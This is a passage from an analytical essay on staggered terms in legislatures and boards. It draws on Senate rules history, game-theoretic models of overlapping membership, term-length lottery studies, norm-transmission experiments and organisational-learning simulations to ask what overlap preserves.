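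The reply is convincing on continuity, but it does not save the argument that Bruhl attacks. Point of Order treats entrenchment as a separate issue and defends it on other grounds, quoting Thomas Jefferson's view that fixed rules protect a minority from the majority's convenience. That is a serious argument, but it does not depend on staggered terms and would apply equally well to the House. A chamber can have continuing rules without overlapping members and without making those rules hard to change, as the British House of Commons does. All its members lose their seats when Parliament is dissolved, yet its standing orders continue into the next Parliament, and a simple majority can change them at any time.

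Senators have since found a way around the entrenched rule. In November 2013 the Democratic majority voted to overrule the presiding officer's reading of the rule on ending debate, allowing a simple majority to end debate on most nominations. The Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations in April 2017. Neither party waited for the first day of a Congress or changed the text of the rule. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that the Democrats' new majority will be too small to end a filibuster but large enough to override the rules in effect. The party is divided over whether to do so. The filibuster now depends on what a majority of senators want, so the idea of a continuing body gives it little protection.

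### Chambers that lost their stagger

Other staggered chambers have held elections for every seat at once. Australian voters normally elect about half of their Senate every three years. But if the Senate twice refuses to pass a bill from the lower house, with at least three months between the two attempts, the governor-general may dissolve both houses together, on the prime minister's advice. Australia has had seven of these double dissolutions, most recently in 2016. They give voters a chance to break a deadlock that staggering might otherwise prolong.

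After a double dissolution, the Australian constitution requires senators to divide their seats into classes again. In 2016 they gave six-year terms to the first six senators elected in each state and three-year terms to the other six. American senators assigned their terms by lot in 1789, whereas the majority in the Australian Senate can choose between methods once it knows who would benefit from each.

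Minnesota's senate lost its staggered terms by accident. *How the Senate Lost its Stagger* (Michael, 2019) traces the loss to the state's first constitution, of 1857. Half of the first senators were to serve one year and half two, and all later terms were to last two years. The whole chamber would also face election whenever the legislature redrew the districts. The drafters did not say that staggering should restart after such an election, probably because they thought it obvious. Officials restarted it after new maps in 1860, 1866 and 1871. An amendment in 1877 extended terms to four years, and in 1883 the attorney general, W. J. Hahn, ruled that the constitution did not provide for permanent staggering. The state's supreme court confirmed the practice of electing senators without staggered terms in 1948.

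Michael thinks Hahn was probably wrong about the law. The consequences were still visible in 2018, when Democrats won the governorship and the state House but only one state Senate seat was on the ballot, because of an unexpected vacancy. Republicans kept their one-seat Senate majority, which Michael speculates they would have lost if half the seats had been up for election. The lack of a stagger protected the existing majority from the voters, as one would expect from Wirls's account when a chamber keeps its long terms but loses its partial renewals.

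California kept staggered terms for its state senate, to the disadvantage of some voters. Half the seats are up for election every two years, with odd-numbered districts voting in presidential election years and even-numbered districts at the midterms. The state redraws its districts every ten years, after the census. *One Person, No Vote* (Weston 2012) describes a voter whose home shifts from an odd-numbered to an even-numbered district when the map changes. She voted for a senator in 2008 and expected to vote again in 2012, but her new district does not vote until 2014. An estimated 3.97 million Californians were in this position after the 2010 census, while about 3.9 million others shifted in the opposite direction and got an extra vote.

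California's supreme court had accepted this in 1973, reasoning that a remedy would interfere with the orderly working of the staggered terms. In Florida, by contrast, all state senators stand in the first election after the districts change, some for shortened terms, and the stagger then resumes. Weston recommends the same for California. He recognises that this would interrupt continuity every ten years, but thinks the right to vote matters more.

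All the seats in Florida's senate are vacated at once every ten years, and all the seats in Australia's Senate have been vacated at once seven times since 1901. Few people would say that either chamber became a new institution each time. If they remained the same institutions, their continuity must depend on something other than overlapping membership.

### Whether overlap makes it the same body

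In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined human generations that came and went all at once, like "silk-worms and butterflies", so that each could choose its own government without regard to its ancestors' laws. Real people enter and leave the world every hour, so no generation can start afresh. Hume argued that, for the sake of stability, newcomers have to conform to the constitution they find.

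The defence of Rule V resembles Hume's argument, since a wholly new Senate never meets. But Hume was explaining why overlap makes it unwise to start from nothing, and he also wrote that every human institution needs some innovation. His argument supports keeping old rules until there is a reason to change them, which is Bruhl's "mere continuity", but it doesn't support requiring more than a majority to change them.

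Another comparison is the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved by replacing its planks as they rotted. Philosophers disputed whether it was still the same ship after every plank had been replaced. Thomas Hobbes later added that if someone collected the old planks and rebuilt the ship from them, there would be two candidates for the original. This puzzle is much harder to resolve for a ship than for a senate. If every living former senator met and passed a bill, nobody would mistake them for the Senate, because they would have no authority to legislate.

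Gabriel Uzquiano reached a related conclusion about courts in *The Supreme Court and the Supreme Court Justices* (2004). The Supreme Court cannot be the set of its nine justices, because the Court survives when one justice replaces another, while a set with a different member is a different set. If the same nine people also formed a committee, the Court and the committee would still be two bodies with different powers, and one would have to know which role the members were filling to know which body was acting.

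Derek Parfit's account of personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a better case for overlap. He distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from the continuity that overlapping chains of such connections create. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from age five, but each year of her life is strongly connected to the one before. The Senate's membership has the same structure. No current senator served with Buchanan, but a chain of senators who served together connects today's members to him.

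Parfit's chains, however, consist of memories, intentions and traits of character. Serving in the Senate at the same time is a weaker link. It would preserve the Senate's purposes only if the members who stayed passed them on. Whether long-serving members do this is a question for experiments. Parfit also doubted that such questions of identity always have an answer. He described a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its former members start a club with the same name and rules. We could know everything that happened and still ask whether it was the same club, but he thought there would be nothing left to discover.

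In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit examine how groups make decisions. A group agent is a group organised to hold aims and commitments and act on them as one. It can survive a change of members, but it needs more than a series of majority votes to remain coherent. Suppose three councillors vote on whether to balance the budget, hold taxes steady and raise spending. Any two of these are possible together, but not all three. If each councillor supports a different pair, every proposal passes by two votes to one. The council has then committed itself to something impossible, although each member's views are consistent.

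One solution that List and Pettit discuss is to treat earlier decisions as binding on later ones. If the council has already voted to balance the budget and hold taxes steady, it has to reject higher spending even though two of the three members want it. Another is to let members revise an earlier decision when they discover a conflict. Either procedure can give a group commitments that outlast a particular vote, and neither requires any of the same people to remain, since the next council could inherit the procedure and the record of past decisions.

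An institution can survive without overlapping membership. If American voters replaced all 435 members of the House at a single election, the new members would elect a Speaker and adopt rules in January, and nobody would doubt that they were the House of Representatives. They would have the same constitutional powers, and the statutes that earlier Houses helped pass would still be in force.

The House of Representatives continues as an institution from one numbered House to the next. In a dispute over subpoenas to advisers of President George W. Bush, a federal appeals court suggested that the 110th House would "cease to exist as a legal entity" when its two years were over, as Bruhl reports, but the court was describing only that numbered House. In January 2009 the new House authorised its Judiciary Committee to carry on the case. The House's precedents also last. When rebels tried to force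 through a new rule in 1910, Speaker Joseph Cannon ruled against them on the basis of a precedent from 1873.

Suppose a charity has nine trustees in three classes, and its founders promise to support a local hospital, publish their accounts and never borrow money. Three new trustees arrive each year, and each year they persuade two of the six who remain to abandon one of the promises. After three years, all the founders have left and all the promises have been abandoned. Each board shared six of its nine members with the one before, and the charity still has its original name and bank account. This could be described as the same group changing its mind or as a different group gradually taking over, but either way the overlap preserved none of the promises. The hospital's funding would have been more secure under a board that left all at once, if the charity's deed had required the next trustees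 to keep paying.

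## What members do when their terms end at different times

A trustee with a month left to serve has less to lose by neglecting the job than one with two years left. If all the terms end on the same day, every trustee reaches that point at once. With staggered terms, some trustees always have time left to serve, which can make it easier for a group to keep its members working for one another.

### Cooperation without a shared last day

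In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), Cremer studied organisations that last indefinitely although each member stays for a limited time. He argued that belonging to such an organisation changes what members have to gain from cooperating, so they cooperate more.

If all members of a group leave on one known date, they have no future together in the last period, so nobody can later reward those who worked or punish those who shirked. Anyone who would rather not work then has no reason to. In the period before, members expect no cooperation in the last one whatever they do, so they have no reason to work then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, and cooperation unravels back to the beginning. Members with overlapping terms have no common last period from which this unravelling could start.

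In a simple example, a committee has three members who each serve three periods, and in every period one member leaves and another joins. A member who works for a period loses 3, and everyone on the committee, including the worker, gains 2. The worker therefore ends up 1 worse off than if they had shirked, but the committee as a whole gains 3.

If all three members joined and left together, nobody would work and each would earn 0. With overlapping terms, they can adopt a rule that everyone works except the oldest member, and that if anyone else shirks, everyone stops working. While they follow the rule, two members work in each period and each of the three receives 4. Each worker is left with 1 after subtracting the effort of working, and the oldest keeps all 4.

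| Member's period | Earns under the rule | Gain from not working | Future earnings at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Over a full term, a member earns 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. A newcomer who shirks gets 2 from the middle member's work and then nothing for two periods, because everyone stops working. Since 6 is more than 2, the newcomer works. The middle member also works, because working earns 5 and shirking earns 2.

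The oldest member has no future earnings to lose, so the rule requires no work from members in their last period. The other two work partly for the oldest member's benefit and expect the same treatment when their own last period comes. Each member earns 6 over a term under this rule, but would earn 9 if all three worked in every period.

Cremer also found that an organisation can do best by giving its youngest workers the hardest tasks, partly because newcomers have the most to lose by shirking.

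### When the threat works

The committee's rule depends on members seeing who has worked. Newcomers also have to learn what happened before they arrived, or they won't know whether the committee is still cooperating.

The threat to stop must also be credible. Once everyone else has stopped, a member who works alone loses 1, so nobody has a reason to resume alone. But stopping hurts the whole committee, and a newcomer who had no part in the quarrel has good reason to propose that everyone start working again. If members expect to be forgiven quickly, the threat is too weak. If the committee stopped for only one period after a newcomer shirked, the offender would earn 2, then 0, then 4 as the oldest member, for a total of 6, the same as for working. To make shirking a clear loss, the others have to refuse to work until the offender leaves.

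Michihiro Kandori extended this kind of argument in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992). He showed that if members stay long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. These outcomes include arrangements that suit the members at everyone else's expense. In these models, overlap can make a conspiracy easier to keep up, because conspirators have to rely on one another and a shared last day would give them all a reason to defect. James Wilson, by contrast, expected staggered classes to make it harder for senators to conspire.

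The unravelling argument also depends on members knowing when they will leave for good. Most legislators can stand again. The terms of all US representatives end on the same day, but most expect to return, so the end of a Congress is not their last period together. The argument applies better to bodies whose members cannot serve again, and economists have built separate models of appointments to central banks. Even there, cooperation may last longer than the argument implies, since people in laboratory games often cooperate until shortly before an end they all know is coming.

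### Drawing lots for a longer term

Evidence from legislatures can't test Cremer's model directly, but it can show whether members with more time left work harder. Robert Barro's (1973) and John Ferejohn's (1986) theory of electoral discipline gives a plausible reason to expect that they would do less, because frequent elections make politicians work for the voters and a longer term gives them more freedom to slack.

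A third of US senators are always within two years of an election, which lets researchers compare them with colleagues who have more time left. Several researchers have done this, mostly to see whether senators vote differently as their elections approach, and their results conflict. A basic weakness of the comparison is that the groups won their seats in different years, perhaps with different promises and in a different political mood, so differences in how they vote may have little to do with the time they have left.

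Argentina provided a cleaner comparison. When democracy returned in December 1983, all 254 members of the lower house took office together. Deputies serve four years and voters renew half the house every two, so half of the first deputies had to leave after two years. As in the first US Senate, a lottery decided which ones. Each party's delegation from each province divided its members between two groups, and a public draw on 20 January 1984 gave one group four years and the other two. The parties did not know which group would get the longer term, so they had no reason to put their best people in one rather than the other.

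*Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) compares the two groups over the two years they served together. Deputies with four-year terms attended 3 per cent more floor sessions and 12 per cent more committee sessions. They signed 14 to 19 per cent more committee bills, depending on which characteristics the researchers controlled for, and about twice as many of their own bills became law. They also introduced more bills and gave more speeches, but the evidence for those differences was weak.

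Disappointment at losing the lottery doesn't seem to explain the gap, which lasted well beyond the first few months. If disappointment were the cause, the gap should have been widest just after the draw and then faded. Campaigning doesn't seem to explain it either. If campaigning had kept the short-term deputies from their work, the gap should have grown in the second year and been wider for those from provinces far from Buenos Aires, who had a long way to travel. Dal Bó and Rossi found no consistent sign of either pattern.

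They favour an explanation based on investment. Much legislative work takes a long time to produce results. Bills took an average of 327 days from introduction to approval, and only a quarter of these deputies won re-election. A deputy with two years in office may not find it worthwhile to learn a difficult subject or start an ambitious bill. If this explanation is right, term length should matter less to deputies with safe places on their party's list, who can expect to stay anyway, and the data support this.

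A second lottery, seventeen years later, gave 71 Argentine senators terms of two, four or six years. In the first two years, senators with six-year terms did more than those with four-year terms, although neither group was campaigning yet. Longer terms also seemed to help experienced senators as much as new ones. Dal Bó and Rossi suggest that expertise may go out of date as issues change, so even veterans have to decide whether to renew it. The published version, *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), reports the same effect when the separate measures are combined into one index.

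### Three state senates

Arkansas, Illinois and Texas repeat this lottery after new district maps force all their state senators to stand for election at once. It restores the stagger by giving some seats two-year terms and others four-year terms. In *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, Titiunik (2016) compared the two groups during their first two years. The table gives the average for senators with two-year terms first. An abstention is a recorded vote on which a senator voted neither yes nor no.

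| Senate | Abstentions, two-year and four-year terms | Bills introduced, two-year and four-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% and 2.4% | 50.2 and 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% and 1.1% | 60.1 and 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% and 3.7% | 20.6 and 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% and 10.7% | 80.0 and 67.6 |

The differences in Texas abstentions and Arkansas bills are statistically significant, and the 2003 difference in Texas bills is borderline. The other differences could easily be due to chance. With only 31 to 59 senators in each chamber, the comparison would also miss small effects.

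Texas senators drew their term lengths in late March 1993, more than two months into the session, so Titiunik could compare their behaviour before and after the draw. Those who drew two-year terms had abstained on 2.1 per cent of votes before it, against 2.6 per cent for those who drew four-year terms. Afterwards, the two-year group's rate rose to 4.5 per cent, while the four-year group's hardly changed, at 2.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the shorter term caused the increase.

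The Texas and Arkansas senators did most of this work in the first half of 2003, about a year and a half before the short-term members faced voters again. Late fundraising therefore can't explain the gap, although trips home and public events might. In Illinois, term length had no clear effect on legislative work. Titiunik tentatively suggests that this is because the Illinois senate meets for about 160 days every year and has more staff, while the other two meet for about 60 days every second year, so Illinois senators may have time to both campaign and legislate. The Illinois lottery was also a weaker experiment, because it assigned terms to three blocks of districts instead of to each district separately.

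Titiunik found that term length made no significant difference to how closely senators matched their voters ideologically in any of the three states. She ranked senators from liberal to conservative by their votes, ranked their districts by how residents had voted or by the records of their state representatives, and measured the distance between the two ranks.

Taken together, the lotteries are fairly good evidence that members with more time left in their terms do at least as much work as those with less, and often more. The lotteries are much weaker evidence about staggering as a design. Both groups always sat in the same chamber, so the results can't show how it would have performed if everyone's term had ended together. Some of the extra bills from members with longer terms might have replaced bills that their colleagues would otherwise have introduced. Titiunik warns against drawing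 conclusions about a whole legislature for this reason, though she looked for signs that the two groups were affecting each other and found none.

### Members close to an election

Members of an established staggered chamber usually serve terms of the same length but have different amounts of time left. Japan's House of Councillors, the upper house, renews half its seats every three years. In *The Effects of Election Proximity on Participatory Shirking*, Fukumoto and Matsuo (2015) used this timetable as a natural experiment, comparing members whose terms were about to end with those who had three years left. The two groups swap places at the next election, so a member who wins another term appears on both sides of the comparison. This removes much of the difficulty with comparing US Senate classes. The researchers also corrected for the fact that some members whose terms are ending retire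 instead of running.

Members facing an election came to the chamber less often but tended to speak for longer when they spoke. Fukumoto and Matsuo think campaigning takes up time members would otherwise spend on legislative work. Their finding differs from what Dal Bó and Rossi found in Argentina, but the two are compatible because a member may avoid slow projects throughout a short term and also miss meetings just before it ends.

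Later evidence comes from Japan's lower house, where terms are not staggered and the prime minister can call an early election. *Dissolution risk and legislative effort of politicians* (2022) measured the risk of an early election by how often newspapers discussed one between 2005 and 2016. When the risk rose by one standard deviation, members attended 2.64 fewer meetings a month on average. Members who had won their last election narrowly were among those who reacted most strongly. All lower-house members face this pressure at the same time, while half the members of the House of Councillors have no election of their own to prepare for.

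### Spreading campaigns out or multiplying them

Supporters of staggering can make a good case from the Japanese results. While some members are busy with an election, others keep the committees running and work on bills that will take years to pass. Opponents argue that a staggered chamber has no break from elections, and that members with different amounts of time left will want different things.

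The disagreement depends on whether members react only to their own elections or to every election in the chamber. Suppose a chamber has six-year terms and members are distracted for one year before an election. If all the terms end together, the whole chamber is distracted for one year in six. With three staggered classes, there is an election every two years, so three years in every six are pre-election years. If only the members up for election react, a third of the chamber is distracted in each of those years, so the total is the same but spread over more years. If everyone reacts to every election, the whole chamber is distracted for three years in six, which is triple the total without staggering.

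The DFG project on four upper houses, including Japan's, found that all members react to an approaching election. In *The electoral connection in staggered parliaments*, Willumsen, Stecker and Goetz (2018) found that activity increased mainly in bills and, to a lesser extent, in amendments, with no significant difference between members who had to face the voters and those who did not. They tentatively attribute this similarity to political parties, which have a stake in every election even when a particular member does not.

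Other evidence supports their explanation. Argentine legislators told Dal Bó and Rossi that campaigning there is largely a team effort by the party, and that members who are not running often take part. In Texas, state senators with four-year terms raised an average of about $238,000 in the second half of 2004, two years before their own elections. Colleagues on the ballot that November raised about $196,000, a difference that is not statistically significant. In Illinois, senators facing an election raised more than twice as much as the rest in the same months. Arkansas bans senators from raising money more than two years before an election, and its senators with longer terms raised very little. A rule like that would probably do more to reduce the time members spend on fundraising than changing how terms overlap.

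In Japan's upper house, Fukumoto and Matsuo found a difference between the classes in attendance at meetings, while Willumsen and colleagues found none in the introduction of bills. This may be because members can decide for themselves whether to skip a meeting, while their party decides when they introduce bills. If that is right, staggering could keep part of the chamber at work through an election season, but electoral politics could still influence that work. The extra bills are not necessarily a distraction, since some of them may be good.

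There is less evidence that members with time left will restrain colleagues who want to spend public money on winning votes, as people have traditionally hoped. Many models of elections assume that voters mostly remember what a politician has done for them lately. If so, a popular project is worth most to a senator who is about to face them, and a colleague four years from an election can agree to it now in return for the same favour later. Members of Cremer's committee cooperate in much the same way, contributing early and benefiting at the end. The senators' cooperation would leave taxpayers paying for both projects.

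## How newcomers learn norms and knowledge from members who stay

An exchange of favours between members who leave at different times lasts only if newcomers learn to take part. A group's other unwritten habits, such as who speaks first or how much evidence is enough, also last only if newcomers learn them. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how long such habits last by establishing an unusual habit in a small group and then replacing its members one at a time.

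### Replacing a group one member at a time

The best-known early experiment, Jacobs and Campbell's *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition* (1961), used an optical illusion in which a small fixed light seems to move in a completely dark room. Because the light is still, nobody can check how far it moved, so people who estimate the distance aloud in a group rely heavily on one another. Some participants were secretly collaborators of the researchers and claimed to see the light move 15 or 16 inches. Without collaborators, the average estimate was about 4 inches.

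The groups had two to four members and began with one to three plants. After each round of estimates, called a generation, a newcomer replaced one member, starting with the plants. In the version with the strongest influence, described in MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), a group of four started with three plants and had none by the fourth generation. The exaggeration outlasted the plants by several generations, so people who had never met a plant were learning it from others. Jacobs and Campbell had thought a group like this might keep it going indefinitely, but estimates fell sharply towards 4 inches in every version, and the number of plants made little clear difference.

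The norm could disappear without anyone rejecting it. In Jacobs and Campbell's explanation, each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the members they learned from, and then became a model for the next newcomer. To see how these small losses add up, suppose that each newcomer to a group of four tries to copy the average of the three members who stay, but loses a tenth of the exaggeration. The first newcomer keeps 90 per cent of the original exaggeration, the fifth about 74 per cent and the thirteenth only about half.

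Weick and Gilfillan replaced the illusion with a game in *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture* (1971). Without communicating, three men each had to choose a number from 0 to 10 so that the three numbers added up to a target. They needed a shared procedure, and at least 25 different procedures would work. The researchers gave some groups an easy procedure and others a needlessly complicated one, then replaced one man at a time for eleven generations. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy.

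The experimenters told every newcomer what the group's official procedure was. The complicated procedures disappeared anyway, so telling newcomers the rules accurately was not enough to preserve a practice that made the task harder. But when several practices worked equally well, the groups kept the one they had inherited.

Useful knowledge can pass down in the same way. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses*, repeatedly replaced participants to test whether improvements at a task could build up over generations. Participants made paper aeroplanes or spaghetti towers, and later ones generally did better than earlier ones. They could tell whether a new aeroplane design worked as soon as they flew it, whereas members of a court or a central bank may wait years to learn whether a decision was right and have more reason to rely on their colleagues' judgment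 in the meantime.

### How far a norm can stray

MacNeil and Sherif thought Jacobs and Campbell's norm was too strange to survive. They repeated the experiment with groups of four teenage boys. In some groups the plants gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12, and in others 15 to 21 inches, centred on 18. In each generation every boy called out 30 estimates, and a newcomer replaced one member during a five-minute break. The plants were gone after three generations, and the groups continued for eight more. Groups that never had plants gave median estimates between 4 and 6 inches.

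| Generation after the plants left | Median estimate, 12-inch groups | Median estimate, 18-inch groups | Newcomer's estimates within the plants' range, 12-inch groups | Newcomer's estimates within the plants' range, 18-inch groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.2 inches | 16.5 inches | 93% | 55% |
| 2nd | 10.5 inches | 12.5 inches | 82% | 23% |
| 4th | 9.5 inches | 7.7 inches | 70% | 5% |
| 6th | 8.2 inches | 6.5 inches | 29% | 0% |
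| 8th | 7.5 inches | 6.0 inches | 25% | 0% |

The norm decayed much faster when the plants had exaggerated more. From the fourth generation on, the groups that had started at 18 inches gave lower estimates than those that had started at 12. There were only two groups of each kind, which makes the individual percentages unreliable, but the difference in decay between the two norms is large.

If the longest-serving member always left first, nobody in the fourth generation had ever sat with a plant. Yet 72 per cent of estimates in the 12-inch groups were still within the plants' range. This is good evidence that overlap can carry a norm beyond the people who introduced it, and equally good evidence that it can preserve a mistake. The researchers had invented the 12-inch figure, and it persisted even though nobody gained from it and every boy could look at the light for himself.

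MacNeil and Sherif also blamed the narrowness of the earlier norm. People's natural estimates spread over about 7 inches, but Jacobs and Campbell's confederates gave only estimates of 15 or 16 inches, which left newcomers almost no room to vary. This explanation is plausible, because most social norms allow some variation. But MacNeil and Sherif did not test a narrow norm themselves, and they also doubled the distance to the light, so they can't tell how much of the difference between the two experiments came from the width of the norm.

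The illusion also differs from many institutions in having a natural estimate that draws people back. MacNeil and Sherif point out that English spelling has lasted for centuries even though it is highly arbitrary, partly because Norman-French scribes wrote English words by French rules. A body's norms are probably safest when newcomers have no strong reason to prefer something else. Norms that restrain members from doing what suits them, such as a majority's habit of consulting the minority, are more like the complicated procedures in Weick and Gilfillan's game, and overlapping membership alone may not preserve them for long.

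### How many veterans a newcomer needs

In a staggered body with k equal classes, a partial renewal leaves at least k − 1 continuing members for every newcomer. This minimum is about one in the French Senate, two in the US Senate and six on the Federal Reserve Board. The groups in these experiments had between one and three continuing members per newcomer.

A higher ratio of veterans to newcomers should help, but the experiments support this only weakly. Jacobs and Campbell saw little effect from adding plants. In MacNeil and Sherif's 18-inch groups, 95 per cent of the newcomer's estimates fell within the prescribed range with three plants, and 69 per cent with one left. In the 12-inch groups, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. The number of veterans may therefore matter most when newcomers would otherwise doubt the norm.

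MacNeil and Sherif give an example from the US Army, where enlisted men used to address officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The old soldiers at first had some success in imposing this custom on the men conscripted for the Second World War, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still followed it. The large number of conscripts must have made the custom harder to enforce. But the conscripts also came from a society with no such forms of address and had a better chance of becoming officers themselves, so the ratio of newcomers to old soldiers doesn't fully explain the decline.

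### Attaching a habit to an office

In a real institution, members see some of their colleagues as chairs, judges or directors as well as individuals. *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (Zucker, 1977) used the moving light to test whether this makes a difference. Some participants simply made their estimates alongside another person. Others were told that they belonged to an organisation, and in a third version one member of the organisation also held the title of "Light Operator".

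The more the setting resembled an institution, the more faithfully participants passed the estimate on, the better they maintained it, and the more they resisted attempts to change it. Although a title gave nobody a better view of the light, newcomers may take an office-holder's estimate as the way the organisation does things and a stranger's as only an opinion. In a review ten years later, Zucker (1987) described institutional patterns as rule-like and embedded in formal structures that do not depend on particular people.

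If Zucker's finding carries over to larger bodies, a court or a senate should need less overlap than a group of strangers to keep its habits, since newcomers can already learn from its offices and procedures what to take seriously. Its members should also find it harder to drop a bad habit. However, legislators and directors often have something to gain by departing from a norm, unlike Zucker's participants, who were estimating the movement of a light.

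### An organisation that learns from its members

All these experiments treat newcomers as people who copy, but newcomers may also know things that the veterans don't. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) presents a simulation in which this knowledge is their main contribution.

March's model has 30 facts about the world, each either 1 or −1, which nobody observes directly. An organisation has 50 members, and each member's belief about a fact is 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has a "code" of shared rules, procedures and received wisdom. The members start with random beliefs, and the code starts at 0 on every fact.

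In every round, a member who disagrees with the code on a fact adopts the code's belief with probability p₁, which measures how quickly the organisation socialises people. If the code has no belief about that fact, the member's belief stays the same. The code also learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If a majority of them disagree with the code on a fact, it switches to their belief with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ measures how readily the code learns and k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. For example, if six members are right about more facts than the code, and four of them disagree with it on one fact while two agree, then k is 2. If p₂ is 0.5, the code changes with a probability of 75 per cent.

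With a fixed membership, everyone ends up with the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops. Fast socialisation makes this happen too early, because the organisation's code of shared beliefs can be updated only from members who differ from it, and members who adopt its views immediately no longer do. March found that the organisation ended up with the most knowledge when members learned slowly from the code and the code was updated quickly from them. At any given average learning speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group who all learned at the same rate. The slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, and the fast learners gained most from it.

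March then gave every member the same chance of leaving in each round, and replaced those who left with newcomers who held random beliefs. More turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge, because newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. Turnover also made the code worse when members learned slowly, since people left before they had absorbed much, but a moderate amount improved the code when members learned quickly, because it brought in people who did not yet agree with it.

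Very fast turnover is still harmful, because complete newcomers can rarely improve a code that is already mostly right. A newcomer is right about 10 of the 30 facts on average. Once the code is right about 20, an organisation that replaced all 50 members every round would get a newcomer who was right about more facts than the code only about once every 450 rounds. The people who can improve the code are mostly members who have stayed long enough to learn much of what it contains but still hold some different views.

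Turnover matters most when the world changes. In another simulation, each fact had a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each round, so about six of the 30 changed every ten rounds. With a fixed membership, the code improved for a while, then became outdated until it was no better than guesswork. By then the members agreed with one another and with the code, so nobody could correct it. When each member had a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each round, so that five of the 50 were replaced on average, the code stayed moderately accurate.

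March warns that this benefit shrinks if the organisation chooses recruits who already share its views. A board that nominates people like its current directors could fill vacancies regularly and still learn little from the newcomers. He also notes that, in a changing world, each member does best by staying while others come and go, so members have a reason to seek secure positions for themselves and deny them to others.

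These results support turnover more than overlap as a way of keeping knowledge. Members of March's organisation never learn from one another. Its memory is held entirely in the code, which already contains most of what the veterans know, so if all 50 left on the same day, their replacements would inherit everything in it. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from one another and added tacit knowledge, which people cannot write down. They report that this qualifies March's conclusions. A committee can file its past decisions, but it can't easily record how to tell when a colleague is ready to compromise, so a newcomer has to learn that by working with someone who knows it.

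### Turnover in workplaces

Studies of employees suggest that turnover is usually harmful but that its average effect is small. In *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013), Park and Shaw combined results from 110 independent samples and found a weak correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. Differences in turnover would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in performance. Hancock and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.03 in another meta-analysis from the same year.

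Park and Shaw found a correlation of −0.15 between resignations and organisational performance but almost none for dismissals, perhaps because organisations would like to keep more of the people who resign. Fixed terms remove good and bad members alike. The correlations do not show how much turnover harms performance, because people also leave organisations that are already doing badly.

These studies measure the average rate of turnover, whereas staggering changes how departures are spread over time. Even a precise estimate of the harm would therefore not settle whether terms should be staggered.

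*Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008) helps explain when newcomers can manage without experienced colleagues. Ton and Huckman followed the stores of a large American retail chain for 48 months. Higher turnover generally went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but they found no such harm in stores whose managers insisted on the chain's standard procedures. Written procedures seem to have replaced some of what experienced staff would otherwise have passed on, as the code does in March's model. But all the stores had access to these procedures, so the difference came from managers who made people follow them. Shop work is also easier to standardise than the work of a court or a legislature.

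### Norms that newcomers seldom see

A newcomer without instructions can still work out many of a group's rules by watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that do this. The agents, which are not language models, collect apples beside a river in a simple game world, where apples grow back more slowly as the river becomes polluted. The experienced agents follow rules about property and shared work. One forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires agents in the cleaning role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

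A new agent initially assigns a low probability to any particular rule, but it assumes that the others share some set of rules. When it sees another agent do something costly, such as leaving the apples to clean the river, it raises its probability that a rule requires this. In one version, it starts to obey a rule once that probability passes a threshold. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that the agents' shared knowledge of the rules persisted as inexperienced agents replaced experienced ones that "died".

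This kind of learning depends on how often a rule is used. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the cleaning rule exists, and that an agent would clean the river 90 per cent of the time if it does and 10 per cent of the time if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, each cleaning the newcomer sees multiplies the odds that the rule exists by nine.

| Cleanings seen | Probability that the rule exists |
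|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 97% |

If the threshold is 50 per cent, the newcomer needs to see the river cleaned twice before it will clean the river itself. If pollution reaches the critical level only once before the experienced agents leave, the newcomer won't clean the river the next time pollution reaches that level. Agents who join later will see the river left dirty and take that as evidence against the rule. A useful rule can therefore disappear even if no agent objects to it.

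The agents' method also helps bad habits spread. To keep the calculation manageable, each agent assumes the others already know the rules for certain. An agent that is only guessing therefore looks the same as one following an established rule, and others may copy it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan present this as a strength because it lets a group with no settled rules agree on some. In a body with many newcomers, it could also turn one member's mistake into a convention.

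Unlike these agents, people can ask questions, but they have the same difficulty with rare events. If a type of crisis occurs at random, once every twenty years on average, a senator has about a 26 per cent chance of experiencing one during a single six-year term, and a board member has about a 50 per cent chance during a fourteen-year term. If several years pass without a crisis, every member who remembers the last one may leave on schedule. A written record of what the body did and why is then more useful than overlap, as is a rehearsal held while someone who was there can still correct the newcomers.

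## Central banks and protection from removal

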